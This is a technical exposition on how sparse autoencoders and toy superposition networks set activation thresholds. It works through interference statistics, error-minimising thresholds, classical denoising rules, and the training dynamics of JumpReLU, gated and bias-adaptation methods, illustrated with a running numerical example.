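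To classify 95% of inputs correctly, the best threshold needs about 2,400 dimensions and the midpoint about 3,100. (The earlier normal estimate of 3,300 was for keeping every interference term below 0.5 in size. It counted large negative interference on absent features as a failure, which a one-sided threshold ignores.)

The midpoint needs more width than the best threshold, and the ratio between them grows as the dictionary grows relative to the number of active features. The ratio reaches four in the limit where ln m is much larger than ln k. Li and colleagues find that, at a fixed width, ln m can go up to about d/(2k) with the best threshold and d/(8k) with the midpoint. A layer that could hold a trillion features with the best threshold would hold about a thousand with the midpoint. Real layers are not in that limit, so the factor of 1.5 in the running example is probably more representative.

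The same paper compares detecting features with computing pairwise conjunctions, where a unit should fire only if two given features are both present. With m = k⁴, t0 is twice t1, and detection needs k(3t1)² = 18k ln k dimensions, which matches the paper's figure. A unit that adds two readings and compares the sum with a single threshold needs k(3t1 + t0)² = 50k ln k dimensions, even with the best threshold, because it must separate the sum of the two weakest present readings from the sum of the strongest present reading and the strongest absent one. Detecting the features first and then combining the results therefore takes fewer dimensions. With the midpoint threshold, the paper gives 72k ln k for conjunctions, and the midpoint formula gives 32k ln k for detection.

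Li and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,024 active features out of about 1.1 trillion, sampling each reading from its exact distribution instead of building the dictionary. At 164,032 dimensions, about 1.3 times 18k ln k, their threshold classified every feature correctly in 4,056 of 4,096 draws. Under the same distribution, the midpoint threshold would produce about 136 false positives per draw. These results confirm that the asymptotic formula is usable at finite sizes, but only for random directions, which the theorem assumes.

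### Weak features

So far every present feature has had magnitude 1. If its magnitude is a, the latent misses it with probability Φ((θ − a)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the running example:

| Magnitude | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at θ = 0.72 | 99% | 86% | 50% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Missed at θ = 0.50 | 89% | 50% | 14% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

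A feature at half strength almost disappears at the threshold that suits features at full strength. One might hope to fix this by giving a feature that is always weak its own lower threshold. For constant magnitude a, the error-minimising rule becomes

θ = a/2 + (σ²/a) ln((1 − p)/p).

As a decreases, the first term falls but the second rises, because a weaker feature changes the reading less and so gives weaker evidence to overcome the prior odds against its presence. The best threshold is lowest at a = 0.66, where it equals σ√(2 ln((1 − p)/p)), or 0.66. It rises for weaker features. At a = 0.5 it is 0.69, which still misses 83% of occurrences, and at a = 0.25 it is 1.01, so the latent should practically never fire. With this much interference, no choice of θ makes a weak, rare feature detectable from a single reading.

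Vompa states that a threshold is guaranteed to separate present from absent features if the largest interference on absent features is below the smallest active magnitude minus the largest interference on active ones. In the normal approximation, with σ unchanged, the required width is k(t0 + t1)² divided by the square of the smallest magnitude. In the running example, a smallest magnitude of 0.5 raises the required width from 1,960 to about 7,900 dimensions. No finite width is enough if active magnitudes can be arbitrarily close to zero.

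In Vompa's support-recovery experiments, an input counts as a success if any threshold separates its readings, but an autoencoder has to use the same threshold on every input. The difference may be small. In Li and colleagues' simulations of units reading two or three features, choosing the threshold after seeing the readings reduced the width needed for a 50% success rate by only 2% to 7%.

When magnitudes run continuously down to zero, no threshold can reliably distinguish a very weak feature from an absent one. Their readings have almost the same distribution, so the latent fires on both about equally often. Suppose magnitudes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues, and the other numbers are the same as in the running example. The mean squared magnitude is 1/3, so σ falls to 0.115. The probability that the feature is present is 3% at a reading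 of 0.3 and 93% at a reading of 0.5. The error-minimising threshold is 0.42, which gives 1.2 false positives and 17 misses out of 40.

Lowering θ to 0.2 would catch 9 more of those features but add more than 400 false positives. Adding dimensions reduces errors slowly. With 10,000 dimensions instead of 1,000, the best threshold is 0.15 and the latents still miss about 15% of occurrences. Less interference narrows the range of magnitudes in which the two causes look alike, but doesn't eliminate it as long as there is any interference.

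### Unequal costs

Counting errors treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad. If they have different costs, the threshold for a feature of magnitude 1 becomes

θ = 1/2 + σ² [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)].

Someone who wants to find every passage on a topic, and is willing to read some irrelevant ones, might count a miss as ten times as bad as a false positive. In the running example, θ then falls from 0.72 to 0.63, with 8.3 false positives and 1.3 misses per input. If a false positive is instead ten times as bad as a miss, θ is 0.81, with 0.24 false positives and 7 misses. θ shifts in proportion to the logarithm of this ratio, so even a factor of ten moves it by only 0.09. The midpoint would be optimal only if a miss were 249 times as bad as a false positive, which exactly cancels the rarity of the feature.

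One could also weight misses by magnitude. Missing a feature at 0.1 may do little harm, and the 17 misses in the example with evenly spread magnitudes would then matter less, since most of them are of weakly active features. A training loss also weights the two kinds of error, but not necessarily as a user of the latents would.

### Older threshold rules

Statisticians worked on this problem long before sparse autoencoders, mostly to remove noise from signals and images. In a suitable basis, a typical image has a few large coefficients and many near zero, and measurement noise affects all of them. In *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage*, Donoho and Johnstone (1994) proposed the universal threshold σ√(2 ln m), which is about the height of the largest of m pure noise readings. It removes almost all the noise and can be set without knowing how many signals there are or how strong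 they are.

In the running example, the universal threshold of 0.86 is too high. It gives 0.09 false positives and 9.6 misses per input, about twice the minimum number of errors. Similarly, according to *An invariant bayesian model selection principle for gaussian data*, users often found that the rule oversmooths and loses detail, especially in images. The threshold can also be too low. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, σ is 0.1 and the universal threshold is 0.43, whereas the error-minimising one is 0.56. The rule doesn't use the fact that real signals have magnitude 1, so it doesn't set the threshold further above the noise.

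A less strict rule takes the number of signals into account. *Adapting to Unknown Sparsity by controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Abramovich, Benjamini and colleagues, 2005) gives σ√(2 ln(m/k)) as the appropriate threshold for k signals among m coefficients. This is almost exactly the lowest value, across all magnitudes, of the error-minimising threshold found above, since (1 − p)/p is close to m/k for rare features. In one of the paper's examples, 10 of 10,000 coefficients have magnitude 5.21σ. The appropriate threshold of 3.72σ leaves a total absolute error of 14.4, while a threshold of 3.03σ, which would suit 100 signals, leaves 70.0.

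Usually nobody knows k in advance, and Abramovich and colleagues therefore study a threshold that adapts to the data. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of firings that are false. The user picks a limit q, such as 5%, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the m readings by size, ignoring sign.
2. Compare the j-th largest with the level that pure noise exceeds with probability qj/m.
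3. Find the largest j whose reading reaches its level, and use that level as the threshold.

At that level, noise alone would produce at most qj firings on average, a share q of the j firings observed. With q = 5% and the 10 signals above, the procedure set the threshold at 4.02σ and kept 12 coefficients, 2 of them false. With 100 signals of magnitude 4.52σ, it set the threshold at 3.54σ and kept 84 coefficients, 5 of them false, so it missed 21 signals. The error-minimising formula, adjusted for noise of either sign, gives similar thresholds for these examples, 4.06σ and 3.43σ.

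Abramovich and colleagues also prove that if q is at most one half, the procedure's worst-case estimation error approaches the lowest that any method can achieve as m grows, over a wide range of sparsity levels. However, this guarantee concerns the accuracy of the estimated magnitudes, and it assumes independent noise of known scale. An encoder with fixed thresholds also cannot carry out the procedure, because the procedure's threshold depends on all the readings for each input.

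*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) analyses algorithms that learn a dictionary by alternating two steps. The first decodes each sample with the current dictionary, using one matrix multiplication and a threshold. The second adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. The paper assumes that every nonzero coefficient is at least C in size and sets the threshold at the midpoint, C/2. It proves that if the current dictionary is already close to the true one, the decoding finds exactly the right features with the right signs on nearly every sample, and the adjustments then bring the dictionary closer.

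The midpoint is good enough there because the assumptions keep interference small. Every overlap must be at most μ/√d for some constant μ, and the number of active features must be at most a small constant times √d/(μ ln d). For d = 1,000, √d/ln d is about 4.6 even before dividing by μ, so the running example's 40 active features far exceed the limit. Arora and colleagues say that the decoding rule fails beyond this limit. For random directions that the decoder knows exactly, Li and colleagues' formula allows many more active features, on the order of d/ln m. The older proof by Arora and colleagues has to cover any dictionary with small overlaps and a decoder that knows the directions only approximately.

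Applied to the running example, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | θ | False positives | Misses out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the smallest magnitude | 0.50 | 62 | 0.25 |
| σ√(2 ln(m/k)) | 0.66 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 5% of firings false | 0.71 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Fewest errors | 0.72 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Universal, σ√(2 ln m) | 0.86 | 0.09 | 9.6 |

In Abramovich and colleagues' examples, the false discovery threshold fell when the number of signals rose from 10 to 100. The noise in denoising comes from the measurement, so σ stays the same however many signals there are. In superposition, the best threshold rose from 0.72 to 0.89 when the features became twice as frequent, even though it fell as a multiple of σ, from 3.6σ to 3.1σ. It rose because the other features are the noise, and σ grows faster than the multiple shrinks. A rule that allows 5% of firings to be false would raise θ from 0.71 to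 almost 1.00 when p doubles, and the latents would then miss half of their features' occurrences.

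## Where training puts the threshold

The rules so far require p, σ and the feature's magnitude, and nobody knows these for a language model. A sparse autoencoder instead learns θ along with its weights during training. The training loss has no term for false positives or missed activations, so the threshold that minimises the loss can differ from the one with the fewest detection errors.

### A loss that is flat in θ

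Suppose one latent of a JumpReLU autoencoder with an L0 penalty has a pre-activation of 0.6 on some input. As the latent's threshold θ varies, the loss on this input takes only two values, one when the latent fires and one when it is silent. The loss jumps at θ = 0.6 and its derivative with respect to θ is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent would leave θ where it started.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this in the JumpReLU paper by differentiating the average loss over all inputs, which changes smoothly with θ. If θ rises by a small amount δ, the latent falls silent on the inputs whose pre-activation lies between θ and θ + δ. Their share of all inputs is δ times the probability density of pre-activations at θ. Each of them saves the penalty λ but usually increases the reconstruction error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

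density at θ × (average increase in error at pre-activation θ − λ).

The increase in error follows from comparing the two cases. Let r be what remains of the activation x after subtracting the decoder bias and the contributions of all the other active latents. Let w be this latent's decoder direction, with length 1, and let c = r · w. This c is the coefficient left for the latent to explain. If the latent stays silent, the squared error is ‖r‖². If it fires with value θ, the squared error is

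‖r − θw‖² = ‖r‖² − 2θc + θ².

Silencing the latent thus raises the error by 2θc − θ². Training stops moving θ when the average increase equals the penalty:

2θ E[c | pre-activation = θ] − θ² = λ.

This balance condition involves only the inputs right at the threshold. Inputs with a much higher pre-activation don't directly affect θ, however well or badly the latent reconstructs them.

### Estimating the slope from nearby inputs

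In a finite batch, almost no pre-activation equals θ exactly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use all inputs whose pre-activation falls within a window around θ of width ε, called the bandwidth. For each of these inputs, they compute 2θ w · (x − x̂) − λ. They then sum these values and divide by ε times the batch size to estimate the slope. In code, this replaces the true derivative of the jump, which is useless, with a narrow rectangle. Other shapes worked about as well in their tests.

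The estimator uses the full residual x − x̂. When the latent fires, its own output has already been subtracted from this residual, so inputs just above the threshold contribute 2θ(c − θ), while inputs just below contribute 2θc. In a narrow window the two groups are about the same size, so the average is 2θc − θ², as the balance condition requires.

The estimate is noisy if the window is narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is wide, because it then includes inputs on which the feature is much more or much less likely to be present than at θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale the activations to a mean squared length of 1 and start with both θ and ε at 0.001. They found these values by trial, and the same values worked for models from a single layer up to Gemma 2 9B.

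In the running example (d = 1,000, m = 10,000, p = 0.004, σ = 0.2), the mean squared length is about 40, so the same scaling divides every magnitude by 6.3. Both starting values are therefore 0.0063 in the example's own units, about 3% of σ. At these values, a latent that already reads along its feature's direction would have about 50 inputs in the window in each batch of 4,096, the paper's batch size. If θ had reached 0.73, only one input would fall in the window about every seven batches. The noise can still average out over many steps because each update moves θ very little. A window ten times as wide would contain ten times as many inputs, but the probability that the feature is present would rise from 38% at the window's lower edge to 75% at its upper edge.

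Early in training, when θ is close to zero, 2θc and θ² are both tiny, so the slope is nearly −λ times the density. The penalty alone then pushes the threshold up. The L0 penalty has no direct effect on the encoder and decoder weights, which learn only from the reconstruction error.

The method is still in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU thresholds with an L0 penalty and lists the bandwidth as an additional setting that affects gradient accuracy. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, starts both the threshold and the bandwidth at 1.0 because that worked better on its data. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the pre-activations.

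### Thresholds without and with interference

Without interference, and with a latent that reads along its decoder direction, the pre-activation is itself the coefficient c. The balance condition becomes 2θ² − θ² = λ, so

θ = √λ.

The same rule follows from the simpler problem of choosing an output f to minimise (z − f)² plus a penalty of λ if f isn't zero. The total is λ if we keep z and z² if we drop it, so the best choice is to keep z if it exceeds √λ. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows more generally that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, which keeps the K largest values on each input, all solve such a problem for some sparsity penalty.

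Interference separates z from c. To see by how much, assume that the other latents reconstruct their features correctly. Subtracting their contributions then removes all the interference from r, and c is the feature's true magnitude. If that magnitude is always 0 or 1, the average of c at a given reading is the probability that the feature is present, and the balance condition becomes

P(present | θ) = θ/2 + λ/(2θ).

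Here θ is in units of the feature's magnitude and λ in units of its square. With a penalty of λ = 0.3, each firing increases the loss by 30% of the squared error from missing the feature completely.

Even with no penalty on activity (λ = 0), the threshold is positive. If the feature is absent, a latent that fires at θ = 0.7 adds 0.49 to the squared error. If the feature is present, the same firing reduces the error by 0.91, from 1 to 0.09. The two effects balance when the feature is present with probability 0.35, which is θ/2. Below that probability, firing increases the expected reconstruction error.

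In the running example, the balance condition gives the following thresholds, with errors counted per input.

| λ | √λ | θ with interference | False positives | Misses out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.3 only moves the threshold from 0.70 to 0.73, because the probability of presence rises so steeply with the reading that a small increase in θ offsets the larger penalty. At λ = 0.3, the interference-free rule would set the threshold at 0.55 and produce 31 false positives per input. The error-minimising threshold of 0.72, at which presence and absence are equally likely, corresponds to λ = θ(1 − θ), or about 0.20. If λ exceeds 1, the penalty for firing is always larger than the resulting reduction in reconstruction error, so θ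 keeps rising until the latent is dead.

Doubling the density p to 0.008 raises the trained threshold at λ = 0.3 from 0.73 to 0.93. The error-minimising threshold also rises, from 0.72 to 0.89, while √λ stays the same.

The penalty matters more if magnitudes reach down to zero. In the earlier example, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and σ is 0.115. At λ = 0, the balance condition gives almost exactly the error-minimising threshold, 0.42. At λ = 0.3, it gives 0.55, the same as the interference-free rule, because interference almost never reaches that height. The latents then miss about 22 of the 40 active features, compared with 17 at a threshold of 0.42. The five extra features are so weak that detecting them would reduce the error by less than the penalty it would add.

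### When the other latents are wrong

The assumption that the other latents are correct does a lot of work in these calculations. Suppose that they remove only a share s of the interference on average. The rest remains in r, and the latent can reduce the reconstruction error by firing on it, even though its own feature is absent. For magnitudes of 0 or 1, the balance condition becomes

2sθ P(present | θ) + (1 − 2s)θ² = λ.

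With λ = 0, the threshold in the running example falls from 0.70 at s = 1 to 0.67 at s = 0.75. At s = 0.5, no positive threshold satisfies the condition, and the latent lowers the error on average by firing on any positive reading. If the other latents explain nothing (s = 0), the threshold is √λ again, however much interference there is.

A poor dictionary therefore leads to more false positives than the table suggests. If a dictionary covers only a quarter of the active directions, as in an earlier example, correct latents can remove only about a quarter of the interference. The loss is then lower when the remaining latents approximate content that none of them represents. The threshold may also behave differently early in training, before the dictionary has learned most features.

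√λ is a poor guide to the thresholds that autoencoders learn when trained on a language model. A lower penalty gives a higher L0, so the rule predicts lower thresholds in autoencoders with more active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found the opposite in JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, where thresholds rose as L0 rose. In BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest activations across a batch, the threshold was much higher and fell as L0 rose.

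The encoder's bias also rose with L0, which is probably part of the explanation. The pre-activation includes this bias, so the projection only has to reach θ minus the bias, and a higher θ may just offset a higher bias. A reported θ is therefore hard to interpret without the bias and the length of the encoder direction. In the same experiment, thresholds also differed more between latents at higher L0, as one would expect if training adapts each threshold to its feature and level of interference.

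### The gated loss

The gated autoencoder has the same problem with derivatives. Its gate outputs 0 or 1, so the reconstruction error gives no gradient to the gate's bias, which sets the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this with a second reconstruction. If g is the gate's pre-activation, W_gate x + b_gate, the training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(g_i) + ‖x − x̂_aux‖²,

where x̂_aux is the decoder's output when it receives ReLU(g) instead of f. The last two terms are the loss of an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and only they train the gate's bias. Without the auxiliary term, the penalty would simply close every gate. With it, the gate's pre-activation has to be large enough to help rebuild the activation. The gate's directions also learn from the main reconstruction, because the magnitude path shares them.

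The decoder is held fixed in the auxiliary term, so the shrunken values in ReLU(g) don't influence the dictionary. On a small one-layer language model, letting this term update the decoder made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy worse. The second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by about 50%, although generating the language model's activations often takes most of the time.

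For one feature of magnitude a without noise, the sum of the penalty and the auxiliary term is smallest at g = a − λ/2, the same shrunken value as in ordinary L1 training. The gate therefore opens when a exceeds λ/2, while the magnitude path still returns a without shrinkage. This threshold follows only if a varies. If a is always 1, many combinations of scale and bias give the same g, so the loss doesn't determine where the gate opens.

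The thresholds λ/2 and √λ are not directly comparable, because λ is the penalty per unit of activation in the gated loss and the penalty per firing in the JumpReLU loss. At λ = 0 neither loss has a penalty, so the effect of interference can be compared. In the running example, again with all other features reconstructed correctly, the gate with the best scale and bias opens at about 0.50. This is close to the midpoint rule and gives about 62 false positives per input, compared with 2.5 for JumpReLU. At λ = 0.3 the gate opens at about 0.56 and gives 25 false positives per input.

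The difference arises because ReLU(g) is close to zero just above its opening point, so a false positive there adds almost nothing to the auxiliary error. The autoencoder's actual output jumps to 0.5 or more at the same point, but this larger error appears only in the main reconstruction term, which cannot change the gate's bias. A gated autoencoder therefore depends more on its penalty to suppress interference. Trained gated autoencoders need not have many false positives, since a higher λ can raise the threshold to any desired level.

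### Choosing a firing rate

With either loss, a researcher has to choose λ, train the autoencoder and then see how many latents are active. One can instead choose how often latents should fire and let training find the thresholds. Such a choice limits precision, whatever the encoder does. If a feature is present on a share f of inputs and its latent fires on a share r, the correct firings make up at most a share f of all inputs. Therefore

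precision ≤ f/r and recall ≤ r/f.

If a latent fires twice as often as its feature occurs, at least half of its activations are false positives, and if it fires half as often, it misses at least half of the feature's occurrences.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a target number of active latents, T. They replaced the L0 penalty with

λ (L0/T − 1)²,

where L0 is the number of latents active on the input. An additional firing on an input with n active latents now costs about 2λ(n − T)/T². This replaces λ in the balance condition. It is positive on inputs with more than T active latents and negative on those with fewer, where the loss rewards any additional firing. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1, the trained autoencoders came close to their targets. They reconstructed activations about as accurately as autoencoders trained with the ordinary penalty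 at the same L0.

In the running example, 40 features are active. If the penalty is strong enough to hold L0 at the target, a target of 40 puts the threshold θ at 0.70. A target of 20 raises θ to 1.00, and the latents miss half of the occurrences. A target of 80 lowers it to 0.53, and about half of the firings are false. The loss only counts active latents, so researchers can't use it to determine which target is right.

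Training can also miss the target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a target L0 of 256 while adding random noise to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, only 122 and 203 latents were active, because the noise pushed pre-activations below the threshold faster than training could lower it. At another noise level, L0 overshot the target by 30%. This noise was artificial, unlike interference, but the result shows that the penalty doesn't fix the firing rate as strictly as TopK does. *SynthSAEBench* instead keeps the ordinary L0 penalty and adjusts λ automatically during training until L0 reaches its target. The penalty per firing is then the same on every input.

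### Bias adaptation

A target for the total number of active latents still leaves open how often each latent should fire. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give every latent its own target rate and adjust its bias directly, without a sparsity penalty. Their version of JumpReLU returns the projection itself whenever the projection plus the bias b is at least zero, so the threshold on the projection is −b. An ordinary optimiser trains the weights for reconstruction only. Every 50 steps, a separate rule updates the biases:

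1. If a latent has fired more often than its target rate, the rule lowers its bias by a fixed fraction of its largest recent pre-activation.
2. If it has fired on fewer than one input in a million, the rule raises its bias, by an amount that depends on the largest recent pre-activations in its group.
3. Otherwise the bias stays the same.

A latent that fires less often than its target but isn't dead keeps its threshold, so in practice the target works more like an upper limit. The rule also keeps each bias between −1 and 0, on inputs scaled to length 1. The lower bound lets a latent fire more often than its target if its feature is very common. Without this bound, the rule would keep raising such a latent's threshold until it stopped firing.

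Because features differ greatly in frequency, the full method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into equal-sized groups with different targets. The default is ten groups, with targets decreasing geometrically from 10% to 0.1% of inputs.

### When a fixed rate recovers the features

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method finds the correct feature directions. The proof fixes the biases, uses a smooth approximation to ReLU, and assumes random Gaussian feature directions. It also assumes a limit on the number of active features per input that is much stricter than the running example's 40.

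Under these assumptions, a latent's pre-activation is approximately normal, with mean b and standard deviation 1 in the paper's scaling. It stays approximately normal for the first few training steps, even though the weights then depend on the data. The proof uses the conditioning technique from Bayati and Montanari's analysis of message passing. A fixed bias therefore gives a fixed firing rate, equal to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −b. A rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations, and a rate of 0.1% requires 3.09.

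For a feature with frequency f, the theorem allows target rates from about f up to the smaller of

f^((1 + h²)/2) and d × f,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The number h depends on the distribution of the magnitudes. When h is close to zero, the first limit is about √f. With three equally strong features on each input, h² is 1/3 and the limit is f^(2/3), which is lower than √f.

A firing rate well above f can work because the latent only has to learn a direction. The feature is absent on most firings, but those inputs contain many different features, whose effects on the weights largely cancel. The target feature is the common element and can still dominate the update. This fails when the latent fires on the order of d times for each real occurrence, so the limit is d × f. Assuming h is close to zero, that limit is the lower of the two only if there are more than about d² features, or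 2.4 million for d = 1,536.

The theorem has other conditions:

- All features must occur about equally often, up to logarithmic factors, and must have a substantial magnitude on a reasonable share of their occurrences.
- Two features must rarely occur together. The share of one feature's occurrences on which any particular other feature is also present must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
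- The autoencoder must be extremely wide. The required number of latents is roughly n × (1/r)^(1/H²), where r is the firing rate and H measures how strong the feature is when present. With three equally strong features per input and a rate of 1%, this is a million times n.

If they hold, then with high probability every feature has at least one latent whose direction becomes almost parallel to it after a constant number of steps.

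The width condition is far too pessimistic. In simulations, Chen and colleagues recovered the features with only a few latents per feature. The proof assumes that latents learn independently, but in real training, once one latent learns a feature, that feature is removed from the residual and other latents can learn different ones. The co-occurrence condition was more accurate. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, the recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or about 6%.

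The simulations also supported the predicted range of rates when there were few dimensions relative to features. With more dimensions, recovery sometimes succeeded at rates outside the range, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Groups with different targets helped when features had unequal frequencies. With a single target, recovery dropped markedly once half the features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the others, while the grouped version still found a good part of them when that ratio was below 0.1. Grouping gave no clear advantage when the features differed in magnitude rather than frequency.

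At a target firing rate of √f, precision can't exceed f/√f = √f. For a feature present on 0.4% of inputs, both the firing rate and the maximum precision are 6.3%. In the running example, the threshold is 0.70 when the rate equals f and 0.31 when it equals √f. A threshold near 0.31 might be good enough to learn the dictionary's directions, but detecting the feature would then require a higher one.

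### Bias adaptation on a language model

Chen and colleagues tested the grouped method on Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on the outputs of three of its feed-forward layers, using 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At the same share of active latents, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and clearly better than L1 training. It also outperformed bias adaptation with a single target rate for all latents.

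TopK required choosing K, and the experiments covered values from 50 to 600. The grouped method was much less sensitive to its settings, as long as it had at least about ten groups and a highest target of 10% to 50%. With a highest target of 5%, reconstruction was worse, probably because very common features could not activate their latents often enough.

If every latent fired at its default target rate, about 1,600 would be active on each token. TopK with K = 300 had a similar reconstruction error, so most latents probably fired well below their targets, as the one-sided update rule allows.

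To check whether separate runs found the same directions, the team trained each method three times from different random starting points and looked for latents with a close match in both other runs. The grouped method was more consistent than TopK. L1 training was more consistent than the grouped method in three of the four comparisons, and less consistent only among the 0.05% of latents with the highest maximum activations.

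A latent whose direction matches across runs can still fire when its feature is absent. The bound on precision applies here too. If a latent in the group with the highest target fires on 10% of tokens and its feature occurs on 1%, at least nine out of ten firings are false.

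## Thresholds in small trained models of superposition

A sparse autoencoder must fit its thresholds to directions that a language model has already learned. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues built to demonstrate superposition, training sets the feature directions and the threshold together. Researchers also know every feature's true magnitude in these networks, so they can see which interference the learned directions prevent and which the threshold has to filter out.

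### Why negative overlaps cost nothing

The network takes a list a of m feature magnitudes. Each magnitude is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network then computes

x = W a

â = ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The first step compresses the magnitudes into d numbers, and the second tries to recover them. Column i of W, written w_i, is both the direction in which the network stores feature i and the direction along which it reads that feature. The second step therefore has the form of a ReLU encoder, and the bias b sets the threshold. Training minimises the squared difference between a and â. (Elhage and colleagues sometimes weight features by importance, but the weights are equal in the cases below.)

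For an input on which only feature i is active, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

(a_i − ReLU(‖w_i‖² a_i + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU((w_i · w_j) a_i + b_j)².

The first part measures how well the network recovers the active feature, and the second measures the error that interference causes in all the others. As in the triangle described earlier, negative overlaps add no error as long as the bias isn't positive. A positive overlap adds error unless a negative bias pushes the sum below zero.

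The smallest example has two features in one dimension, stored as +1 and −1. The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but when both are active, the dimension carries only their difference. This adds p²/3 to the average loss, while dropping one of the features would add p/3 − p²/4, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 0.57. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison to show that storing only d features is never optimal for a network whose features are rare and independent. Storing one more feature reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p, while the interference it causes adds an amount proportional to p².

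### The arrangements that training finds

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally frequent features and 30 dimensions, and measured how many dimensions each stored feature takes up. When features are dense, each stored feature takes up one dimension. As features become rarer, this number falls, stays near one half over a wide range of sparsity, and then falls further. Individual features cluster at a few values, each corresponding to a regular arrangement of features.

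| Arrangement | Size | Dimensions per feature | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 features in 3 dimensions | 3/4 | all −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | all −0.50 |
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 3/8 | some positive, some negative |

A network can hold many such groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so that features interfere only within their own group.

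The first three arrangements have no positive overlaps. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, and opposite pairs reach that limit. This probably explains why the networks stay at one half for so long. A network that stores more than two features per dimension must have positive overlaps and has to filter them with a bias.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained similar networks on inputs with small perturbations chosen to increase the loss. These networks stored fewer features, and each remaining feature's overlaps with the others summed to about −1. Elimadi interprets this as a tendency towards opposite pairs. However, the overlaps also sum to −1 in a triangle, a tetrahedron or a pentagon, so the sum alone can't identify the arrangement.

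### What the bias costs in the pentagon

In the trained pentagons, Elhage and colleagues found a slight negative bias and directions somewhat longer than 1. The longer directions partly make up for the shrinkage the bias causes.

The loss for one active feature shows how far training should go. We can fix the pentagon's angles and vary only the bias and the squared length ‖w‖²:

| Bias | Squared length | Own occurrences missed | Each neighbour's occurrences that cause a firing | Squared error |
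|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0% | 100% | 0.053 |
| −0.28 | 1.37 | 21% | 33% | 0.016 |
| −0.52 | 1.67 | 31% | 0% | 0.026 |

The ReLU in the middle row has the lowest loss of any ReLU. Its output still becomes positive when a neighbour's magnitude exceeds about 0.67, and since each feature has two neighbours, only about 55% of its firings are correct. A bias strong enough to remove the remaining interference would increase the loss, because it would add more error to the feature's own magnitude than it would remove from the false positives. A false positive here reaches at most 0.14, so its squared error is at most about 0.02.

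### Large networks

The regular arrangements disappear in large networks. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) trained networks with up to 8,192 equally frequent features, using separate matrices for storing and reading. As the number of features grew, the trained networks treated all features more and more alike. In a network with 512 features and p = 4.5%, each feature contributed about 1.29 times its own magnitude to its output, and every bias was close to −0.18.

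To test whether the interference follows a bell curve, Cowsik and colleagues calculated how strongly a few large overlaps dominate each feature's total. This dominance shrank as the networks grew, as the bell curve requires. The network's output for a feature of magnitude a is then

g × ReLU(a + ν − τ),

where ν is normal interference with standard deviation σ, g is a scale factor and τ is the threshold on the projection. In the network with 512 features, g is 1.29 and τ is 0.18/1.29, or 0.14.

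Training can choose g and τ freely, but σ has a lower limit:

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4) × (m/d − 1).

The first factor is the variance of one feature's magnitude, and the second is the smallest possible total of squared overlaps per feature, the same bound that limits a sparse autoencoder's encoder. Cowsik and colleagues built a set of weights by hand that reaches this bound. These weights form a pattern that resembles a Persian rug, while trained weights look like noise, but both give practically the same loss. The loss here depends only on the overall size of the overlaps, not on the details of the geometry.

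### The best bias and the remaining loss

The best threshold τ balances the cost of false positives against distortion of the true magnitudes. An absent feature contributes at most

(σ²/2) exp(−τ²/2σ²)

to the loss if g is 1. Absent features are about 1/p times as common as present ones, so raising τ remains worthwhile until the exponential has fallen to about p. This gives

τ ≈ σ√(2 ln(1/p)).

Since p = k/m, this is the same threshold that Abramovich and colleagues give for k signals among m coefficients.

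On a present feature, the threshold subtracts τ from the magnitude. The scale factor g can undo the average effect but not the distortion of magnitudes above and below the average. If τ is small, a share Var(a)/E(a²) of τ² remains as error, where the variance and the mean square are those of active magnitudes. With σ² = k E(a²)/d, the loss per feature is then about

2 Var(a) × (p²/r) × ln(1/p), where r = d/m.

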